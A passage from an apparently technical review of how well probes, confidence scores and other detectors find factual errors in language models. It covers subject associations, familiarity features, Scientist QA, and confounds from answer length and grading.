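
0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.85.

A detector that did no better than chance on associated errors would still have a pooled AUROC of 0.84, so someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

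The proportion of associated errors also depends on how popular the subjects are. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the group with the fewest views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the group with the most views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors thus made up about 1% of all errors in the first group and 29% in the second. If the two illustrative AUROCs stayed the same, the pooled score for the most popular subjects would be about 0.81.

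People probably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, so a test set full of obscure people would make a detector look better than it is in everyday use.

However, popularity isn't a dependable sign that an error is hard to detect. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested whether popularity could identify the hardest-to-detect errors on PopQA and found an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. The paper describes these as errors that remain highly consistent, and they may not be the ones that depend most on the subject's name.

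### Does the sorting rule create the result?

Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their strong dependence on the subject, then found that these errors resemble recall. The sorting rule partly guarantees this result. Suppose wrong answers depended on the subject as much as correct ones, with half of each group above the average. A detector that measured only this dependence, and treated stronger dependence as a sign of a correct answer, would have an AUROC of 0.5 over all errors. After sorting, its AUROC would be 0.25 on the associated errors and 0.75 on the unassociated ones, with no change to the model or the detector.

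Only 16% of the actual errors were above the average for correct answers, so most errors did depend less on the subject. But the rule still accounts for part of the gap between the table's two columns. It may also have helped the probes on associated errors. Those errors were all selected for above-average dependence, so a probe trained on them could learn to treat unusually strong dependence as a sign of error. A fairer test would compare associated errors only with correct answers that pass the same cut-off.

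Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting rule makes the attention result unsurprising, and respond with two other interventions: corrupting the hidden states for the subject's name and, separately, those at the last token. Both strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less. The researchers consider this independent confirmation, but the interventions are not fully independent of the sorting rule. Information about the subject reaches the answer through attention, so an answer that changes when attention is blocked will probably also change when that information is corrupted. The page views are better evidence because the sorting rule did not use them.

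Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoid the problem by grouping answers without looking inside the model. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the people and things named in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those named in the model's answer:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either.

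If the question's subject appears in 100 articles, the answer appears in 50, and 30 articles contain both, the overlap is 30/120 = 0.25. The researchers divided the answers into five groups by overlap and tested several detectors, including linear probes, on GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Every detector did worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. This result supports Cheang and colleagues' main claim without relying on their sorting rule, although the groups contain different questions and may differ in other ways.

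Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They invented profiles of 20,000 people and trained small models on some of the profiles. A person's surname determined attributes such as birthplace with a probability the researchers varied; otherwise, the attributes were random. As that probability rose towards 0.9, the detectors became much worse at finding errors. Because the researchers changed only the strength of the association, this is good evidence that associations can cause detectors to fail.

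The experiment also shows that a model can be confidently wrong about someone it has never encountered, because the surname suggests an answer. In the same study, models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often when surnames were more informative, and larger models did no better. The underlying problem seems to be a strong association between question and answer, and a familiar subject is only one source of such associations.

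### How models represent familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found parts of a model's hidden states that respond to whether the model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

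Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then looked for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other across all four categories. One feature was active for names like LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for names the model did not recognise, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

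These features also affected behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about an invented player named Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with the second step of recall. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

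A feature of this kind can't distinguish a true answer from a false one about the same person. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the model computes the feature at the end of the name, before it has processed the word "born", so the value would be the same if the sentence went on to ask something else. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) cites research by Lindsey and colleagues that traced some hallucinations to misfiring "known answer" features.

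Brzezinka's own study found that a model can recognise famous names without being able to describe the people reliably. It tested four Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented names. A linear probe on hidden states from before the answer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model. Brzezinka then asked each model five times who each of 42 famous athletes was. The number of athletes for whom a strict grader accepted all five answers was 0 for the smallest model, 2 and 10 for the middle two, and 19 for the largest. Some of these failures may be due to the grader, which made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit. With a more lenient grader, the count was 6 for the smallest model and 33 for the largest.

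Telling correct answers from wrong ones about the famous athletes was much harder. The probe scored 0.93 in its best case, but in another case it scored below a level that chance alone could produce. Semantic entropy scored at most 0.87.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up study, covered twelve models and 1,440 names, from very popular to invented. It found that familiarity contains some information about errors. For Bielik-11B, a probe trained to separate real names from invented ones did so with an AUROC of 0.93. The same probe predicted whether most of the model's answers about a real name would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. Familiarity still helped predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of subject, so it isn't just a measure of fame.

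The follow-up also repeated the steering experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Pushing its hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies. Random pushes of the same size garbled the text but never produced a refusal. Three other models never refused in 1,600 answers each, although their hidden states also distinguished real names from invented ones. So a model can have a strong familiarity signal that has no visible effect on whether it answers.

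### Errors when the model knows both facts

Familiarity should be least useful when the model knows everything it needs and still gets the answer wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed Scientist QA to test this situation. Each of its 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. One example asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model may choose Einstein despite the word "not" because it associates him with relativity.

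Two separate questions check whether the model knows the deciding fact about each scientist. The table gives results for four models at their lowest reasoning settings. Newer models have since overtaken these four.

| Model | Errors, all questions | Errors when both checks were correct | Share of errors with both checks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
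| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |

Every model made more than half of its errors on questions where it had answered both checks correctly. When Hu and colleagues supplied full profiles of the two scientists, the error rate fell to 3.4% for DeepSeek and close to zero for the others. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because Gemini helped write the questions.

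The models were not simply choosing the more famous scientist. Claude made errors on 17.4% of the questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and on 34.2% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that associations between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field mislead the models.

They also tested six standard detectors on the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across all questions, AUROCs ranged from 0.53 for semantic entropy to 0.66 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. On questions where Llama knew both facts, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.73. This is about as poor as the results on associated errors, and again suggests that standard detectors have trouble when the model draws on knowledge it has.

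However, these detectors can't be responding only to missing knowledge. If they were, they should do worse once the test leaves out questions where the model lacks a fact. The three detectors that use hidden states did slightly better, and the best of them, a linear probe on a middle layer, rose from 0.65 to 0.73. The filter is imperfect, since a model can pass a yes/no check by guessing. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured Llama's knowledge by the probabilities it gave to the facts, and by that measure about 15% of the errors in the "known" group looked like gaps in knowledge.

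### A detector that removes parts of the question

Tong and colleagues built a detector for these errors, and its AUROC was 0.91 on the questions where Llama knew both facts. It works by removing phrases from the question and observing how the model's preference changes. The preference is

margin = score of the model's answer − score of the rival answer,

where each score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The detector divides the question into two-word pieces, neutralises them one at a time and records the change in the margin. It then deletes the most influential piece and repeats the process on what remains. A logistic regression uses these changes, together with hidden states for both answers, to predict whether the original answer was right.

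Removing an influential phrase may affect correct and wrong answers differently. In one example, the model chose Peter Higgs over the correct answer, Stephen Hawking, by a margin of 0.67. Removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate", which had pushed the model towards Higgs, changed the margin to 0.33 in favour of Hawking. In another, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka by a margin of 1.63. Removing the most influential phrase reduced this to 0.01, so the model became unsure but did not switch to the wrong scientist.

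A separate experiment supports this explanation. Tong and colleagues took 91 errors in which one phrase favoured the wrong scientist and another favoured the right one. When they neutralised the phrase that favoured the wrong scientist, the model gave the right answer 52.4% of the time, up from 37.9%. Neutralising a random phrase of the same length barely changed the figure (38.0%).

The detector also has information that the standard ones lack, because it scores the rival answer. In Scientist QA, one of the two candidates must be right, so evidence for the rival counts against the model's answer. The researchers measured how much this helps by removing different parts of the detector. The table gives AUROCs for questions where the model knew both facts.

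| Version of the detector | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| No information about the rival answer | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hidden states for both answers, nothing removed from the question | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Original margin only | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

For Llama, the hidden states for the two answers were almost enough by themselves, so most of the improvement over the standard probe's 0.73 did not require removing anything from the question. The version without the rival answer also beat that probe, with 0.87, so the two sources of information seem to overlap for Llama. Qwen's detector reached 0.86 only with both. The choice of phrases mattered less than the method's rationale might suggest. With randomly chosen pieces of the question, the complete detector still reached 0.89 for Llama, although it dropped to 0.78 for Qwen.

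Familiarity alone can't easily explain these results, because the model knew the deciding facts about both scientists. Its hidden states must contain other information that helps reveal the error, and comparing two answers makes that information easier to use. Comparing answers is harder outside a two-choice test, because someone who asks for the name of a person's father doesn't supply a rival answer, and the system would have to generate one. Tong and colleagues had a language model generate rival answers for two other datasets. On one of them, GSM8K, the detector scored 0.75 for Llama both with and without the rival answer.

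The detector also depends on the model having learned the right facts. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.79 over all the Scientist QA questions, including those where Llama lacked a fact. A fact-checking program that compared the two answers against full profiles of the scientists reached 0.99 on the same questions because it did not rely on what Llama had learned.

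## Do hidden states say more than the model's own confidence?

Hidden states usually contain more information about errors than the model's own confidence does, but often not much more. When a detector already has good measures of confidence, adding hidden states improves its predictions only slightly. The improvement is larger when those measures are poor, and their quality depends on the model, the task and how researchers ask for an answer. The extra information may also be about the question rather than about whether the answer is false.

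### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right:

P(answer is correct | score = s) = s, for every value of s.

Suppose a model gives ten answers a score of 0.7 each, and seven of them are right. The scores are calibrated, but they don't identify the three wrong answers. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) give a more general version of this example in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*. A detector that scores every answer with the model's average accuracy has no calibration error and no ability to rank the answers. A detector can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, since halving calibrated scores ruins their calibration without changing the AUROC.

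A perfect falsity detector would score the seven right answers 1 and the three wrong ones 0. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, as is a score of 0.7 for all ten answers, so good calibration can't show whether a detector responds to uncertainty or to falsity. The two detectors differ in how much information they have about each answer. A score of 0.7 may be the best estimate anyone could make from the model's outputs, in which case only further information could improve on it.

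### Measures of confidence

The simplest measure is token probability. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model gives to the letter it chooses. For longer answers, researchers usually use the length-adjusted probability. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36, and its cube root, 0.71, is the length-adjusted score. Token probability also depends on wording, because a true answer in an unusual phrase can have a low probability. (Lie detectors have a related problem, since false statements may simply be less likely text.)

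Another measure is P(True), the model's own rating of its answer. It performed best among the output scores that Gekhman and colleagues compared with their probe.

The formula for semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings, is

semantic entropy = −sum over meanings c of p(c) × log p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers with meaning c, scaled so that the groups add up to 1. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group. If seven of ten answers to the Connecticut question mean "Hartford" and three mean "New Haven", the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), or about 0.61 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean "New Haven", the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, and every answer is wrong.

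Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which predict the entropy from hidden states without repeated sampling. The probes' training labels record how widely the answers spread, so a model that always answers "Hartford" gets the same label as one that always answers "New Haven". Such a probe can predict errors only to the extent that errors coincide with uncertainty, and it should miss confident errors even if it predicts entropy perfectly.

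These measures don't always agree. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked models short factual questions and then sent follow-up messages, such as a request to answer again. As the conversation continued, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. The length-adjusted probability of its answers often rose over the same turns. P(True) barely moved unless the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, in which case it fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 when the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. A probe could therefore outperform one of these measures and underperform another.

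Tran also trained a linear probe on the models' first answers and applied it unchanged to their second answers. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80 distinct questions wrong both times, and the probe rated the second answer as more likely to be correct for 79 of them. A truth detector's score should not rise when the second answer is also wrong. The score may instead reflect how settled the model is on an answer, or a general change in hidden states later in a conversation. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training data. Llama-3-8B gave it some support, but it did not hold for the four other models.

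### What a probe gets from the output for free

A probe that does as well as the model's confidence needn't have found anything that the outputs lack. The last layer's hidden state, h, determines the next-token probabilities. For a yes/no question, the model's preference is

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) = sigmoid((u_yes − u_no)·h),

where u_yes and u_no are the lists of weights that the model uses to score the two words. This is a linear probe with w = u_yes − u_no and b = 0. (In most models, h here is the hidden state after a final rescaling step.) A probe trained on that hidden state could in principle copy the model's own confidence exactly, then improve on it by adjusting the weights to fit the labels.

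In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined why probes tended to be more accurate than models' outputs. Some researchers had concluded that models know the truth and state something else. The paper describes a model that answers "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its hidden states favours "no".

The researchers tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are far weaker than current models. They used yes/no questions from BoolQ, two-option science questions from SciQ, and true-or-false claims from CREAK. The table shows how often each method picked the right answer.

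| Dataset | GPT2-XL, output | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, output | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its outputs were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. When a probe and an output disagreed, at least one of them usually had low confidence. If the models had encoded the right answers but output wrong ones, the two would often have disagreed with high confidence, with the probe right and the output wrong. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

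Calibration can't fully explain the higher accuracy, though, because a probe that made the model's confidence more realistic without changing which answer ranked highest would pick the same answers. A probe could raise accuracy by correcting a bias towards "true" or "false", which might explain part of the large gap on CREAK, where the model's outputs were barely better than chance. The researchers suspected that a better prompt would have helped there.

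The probes also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Neither source was redundant, and a weighted average of the probe and the model's outputs was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. It raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%.

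### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

A more direct test gives a detector all the available information about the output and then adds the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain as

gain = AUROC(outputs and hidden states) − AUROC(outputs alone).

The baseline combines five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its length and format, its text, the text of the question, and confidence signals. The confidence signals include token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers, but not semantic entropy. A separate logistic regression turns each kind into a score, and another combines the five scores. The full detector adds a sixth score from a probe on the hidden states.

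The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, a model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and must recall its identifier in a public catalogue, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting. A response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. In the second task, the model answers multiple-choice questions with four options.

| Task and model | Outputs alone, AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Gain as a share of the room left |
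|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

The probe alone scores much higher on identifiers than on multiple choice, but it adds far less to the baseline on identifiers. For Qwen, a classifier given only the text of the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.9826. The label depends only on whether an identifier is in the catalogue, and the same identifiers could appear in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could learn which ones are real and which are invented. Even a perfect detector could have improved on Qwen's baseline by only 0.0111.

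The last column divides each gain by the largest gain possible, and on that scale the two tasks look much more alike. The size of a gain may therefore depend more on the strength of the baseline than on how much information the hidden states contain. Another of the paper's tests fits this reading. Li and colleagues divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on each group in turn, counting only that group's identifiers. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.8094 and its gain rose to 0.0285, which is 15% of the largest gain possible.

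Removing the confidence signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline lowered its score from 0.8198 to 0.5684. The gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector's score fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251. A paper that reported only the gain would make the weaker detector look like a large improvement.

Strengthening the baseline reduced Llama's gain. The original baseline included only the text of the chosen option, but Llama usually explained its choice. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline to 0.7689 and reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387, which is 17% of the gap between the new baseline and a perfect score. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, so its gain hardly changed.

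The remaining gains are good evidence that hidden states contain information the baseline lacks, but they don't show what that information is. On the multiple-choice task, each question has one scored answer, and the baseline represents the question by its words and letter sequences. A probe could produce the whole gain by recognising difficult subjects more reliably than the baseline does. The identifier task is even further from a test of truth, because a real identifier counts as correct even if it belongs to a different weakness.

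### Errors the model is confident about

Hidden states would be most useful for finding errors that the model makes with high confidence. To test whether they can find such errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters whether various claims were true. For each model and dataset, the researchers kept the half of the claims for which the probability of "yes" was furthest from 0.5. They ranked those claims by that probability and by a linear probe, then subtracted the probability's AUROC from the probe's.

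The table gives the median lead over the model's own confidence for two kinds of probe, one using the difference between two averages and the other using logistic regression. A positive lead means the probe did better.

| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Lead, difference of averages | Lead, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
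| RTE (whether a statement follows from a passage) | 26% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | 18% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 17% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Both probes beat confidence for every model on TruthfulQA. Their leads were mostly smaller on IMDB, BoolQ and RTE, and for some models they had no lead. Gorbett and colleagues explain that models are usually right when they are confident on those three datasets, so confidence already predicts correctness well and a probe adds little.

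That explanation fits TruthfulQA but not the rest of the table. Geometry of Truth has the fewest confident errors, yet the logistic regression probe beat confidence there for all 15 models. RTE has the second-highest share of confident errors and some of the smallest leads. Confidence can rank even a few errors poorly, because AUROC depends on where the errors fall in the ranking, not how many there are. RTE's results are also noisy, because it has only 277 claims and half of them went into training, which left about 70 in the confident half of the test set.

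Differences between models suggest that a probe's lead also depends on how well the model expresses its confidence. On Geometry of Truth, the logistic regression probe led by 0.54 for GPT-J. Since no probe can score above 1, GPT-J's confidence must have had an AUROC of 0.46 or less, no better than guessing. The probe's lead was much smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters than for the same model without instruction tuning. On IMDB, the leads were 0.00 and 0.39, and on TruthfulQA they were 0.12 and 0.30. So a large lead may mean that a model is poor at answering yes/no questions in that format, rather than that its hidden states are unusually informative.

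### Following the computation through the layers

Eusebi and colleagues compared the model's confidence with a probe that follows how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. In each layer, a component called the MLP adds a list of numbers to the hidden state. They recorded these additions just before the model answered and described them with 11 features per layer. One feature measures whether a layer's addition points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones, which shows whether the layer reinforces or reverses them.

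They tested nine models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they sorted the answers from most to least confident, found the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaged those rates. A lower AURC is better. With one wrong answer out of four, the AURC is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.06 if the wrong answer comes last and (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52 if it comes first.

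The probe had a lower AURC than the probability of the chosen letter in 41 of 45 comparisons. However, the probe also used that probability as an input, which gave it an advantage. Without that input, it had a lower AURC in 35 comparisons.

The gains were largest where the model's confidence worked worst. On HaluSum, which tests whether models recognise faulty summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's AURC fell from 0.42 to 0.21. On CosmosQA, a reading test where every model's AURC was already below 0.08, AURC improved by at most 0.008 and worsened by at most 0.002.

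The researchers also compared answers that a model had given similar probabilities. Within these groups, ranking answers by probability was often close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.6 outside the most confident group, partly because the grouping removes most of the variation in probability. But the probe did better in nearly every group, so it must have used information beyond the probability of the chosen letter.

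That information may still describe the type of question. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, using 8,000 of the dataset's 10,000 questions for the final version. A probe could learn which topics or formats lead that model to make confident errors. In preliminary tests on datasets it wasn't trained on, the probe beat the model's confidence only some of the time.

### Weak baselines and weak probes

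The choice of baseline also matters in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which found a clear advantage for hidden states. For each of 50 science questions, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one. They averaged these differences into a single direction, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along it. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the length-adjusted probability of the answer.

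Question difficulty can't explain that result. Almost every question contributed one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a detector that used only the question would score about 0.5. But the baseline is weak, because it measures the probability the model assigns to each option's text without seeing the other options. Showing the model all four options or asking it to rate each answer would be a fairer test of its confidence.

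The direction also stopped working when the models wrote their own answers. On TriviaQA, Armstrong and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and used the direction to choose one. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the change in answer format, since the direction came from short multiple-choice options.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. On 500 TriviaQA questions, confidence outperformed the probe for five of seven models, which ranged from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest, length-adjusted confidence had an AUROC of 0.752 and the probe 0.671. The biggest gap was for Pythia-6.9B, at 0.761 against 0.660. (The paper's text gives that gap as 0.157, but the scores in its results table differ by 0.101.) The probe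 did better only for the two smallest models, by 0.032 and 0.008.

This comparison favours confidence in two ways. Each probe was trained on only about 400 questions, and the smallest models answered few of them correctly. The probe also used a single hidden state from the start of the response, before the first token or after one of the next few, while the confidence score covered the whole answer. Because the last layer's hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, a probe that does much worse than confidence probably has too little training data or uses the wrong hidden state. Still, for anyone with a few hundred labelled answers, confidence is more accurate and takes less work.

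Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is that it can warn of an error before the model writes anything. For Pythia-1.4B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.663 before the first token and 0.580 four tokens later. They report that this difference remains significant after correcting for tests on seven models, but its p-value of 0.012 is above the corrected threshold of 0.007. A warning before the first token also mainly reflects question difficulty. Some information about confidence is available at that point too, because the model has already computed the probabilities for its first token. Seo and colleagues used these probabilities in their confidence detector.

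### Steering along a detector's direction

If a probe's direction represented truth in a form that the model used, pushing hidden states along it might correct errors. Roy and colleagues tested this by computing

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × v,

where v is the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and correct answers. They changed the hidden state once, at the end of the question and in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried values of α from −3 to 3, measured in standard deviations of the hidden states. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a single wrong answer.

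The researchers offer two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a push at one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. The zeros are some evidence for the second. Each model had well over a hundred wrong answers, and a push that changed many of them would probably have corrected a few by luck, so perhaps the push hardly affected the answers.

Even a strong push along a genuine falsity direction might not correct a factual error. The researchers add the same v to every question, so v can't contain the information that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford. At most, it could help the model favour a correct answer it was already close to giving. That may be why steering has had more success on TruthfulQA. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, that made models' answers on it more accurate. Many TruthfulQA questions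 invite a popular misconception, and a model may have learned both the misconception and the correct answer.

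## How much of a detector's score comes from answer length and dataset construction?

Answer length and dataset construction explain most of some detectors' scores and very little of others'. On short factual questions, answer length alone works about as well as some published detectors. On RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied documents, a rule that uses only the task type does about as well as three published detectors. Trained probes can keep most of their score when researchers hold length or task type fixed, but they often lose it on a new dataset.

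### Length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared label-free detectors with three measures of length: the length of the answer, the average length of ten sampled answers to the same question, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered factual questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the datasets. Perplexity is 1 divided by the length-adjusted probability, so a high value means low confidence.

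| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length over ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy did slightly better than every measure of length. For each model, one of the length measures slightly outperformed EigenScore, which was also strongly correlated with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral).

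Variation in answer length works like a crude version of semantic entropy, because a model that gives the same answer ten times produces ten similar lengths, while a model that is guessing will probably produce a wider range. Length variation and average length each give one score per question, so neither can rank two answers to the same question. Only the length of the answer itself could do that, and its AUROC was below 0.70 for both models. The comparison included no trained probes, so it doesn't show how much a probe relies on length.

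### How word-overlap grading penalises long answers

Part of the link between length and error can come from the grading. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference in the same order. If the answer has n words, the reference has m and the shared sequence has s, then

ROUGE-L = 2s / (n + m).

A common rule counts an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Hartford", the answer "Hartford" scores 2/2 = 1, but "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores 2/7, or 0.29, so the rule marks it as a hallucination. Even an answer that contains the whole reference fails once it is about six times as long as the reference. A detector that responds only to length will then seem to find errors, because the rule labels long answers as wrong.

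*The Illusion of Progress* measured this effect by grading the same answers with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini. On questions from Google searches, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral was 0.852 with ROUGE-L's labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. (The paper reports a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%.) EigenScore fell from 0.873 to 0.669. Llama's scores usually changed less, and on TriviaQA both perplexity and semantic entropy did better with GPT-4o mini's labels. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

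Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers by hand. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, 40% really were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini marked wrong. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary data, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed.

Wrong answers also tended to be longer when GPT-4o mini graded them, so better grading doesn't remove the confound. The paper suggests that models add detail to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Length is a real sign of error in these datasets, but a detector that relies on it would flag a long, correct explanation and miss a false one-word answer.

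### Comparing answers of similar length

Several studies from 2026 hold length fixed. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, gave four models questions and retrieved passages. They matched faithful answers by word count with answers in which a model had changed or added one detail that the passages didn't support. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91, so the models' confidence contained information that length did not.

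These errors were created deliberately, however, and an altered detail is likely to be less probable than the original. Perplexity did much worse on errors that arose naturally. On 875 RAGTruth answers written by other models, its average AUROC was 0.584. When the models had only one passage and could answer freely, the AUROC fell to 0.285 in one case and 0.200 in another, which means perplexity tended to rate unsupported answers as safer than supported ones. The models sometimes filled gaps from memory, which produces highly probable text that the passage doesn't support. Supplying a second passage raised both figures to about 0.75.

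Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores. For Llama-2-13B's responses in RAGTruth, the error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 scores. Within each fifth, its AUROC was close to chance.

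The effect of this control on the other scores varied. For Mistral-7B, the score based on the probability of the whole response and a related score stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups. For two Llama models, the same scores were near or below chance. An attention-based score rose from 0.50 to 0.77 across Llama-2-13B's five groups.

Trained detectors' scores have dropped less when length is controlled for. On RAGTruth, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. The best probe in *Grounding Probes* reached 0.894 on all responses and 0.881 when the paper compared only responses in the same length decile, so length explains little of the probe's score.

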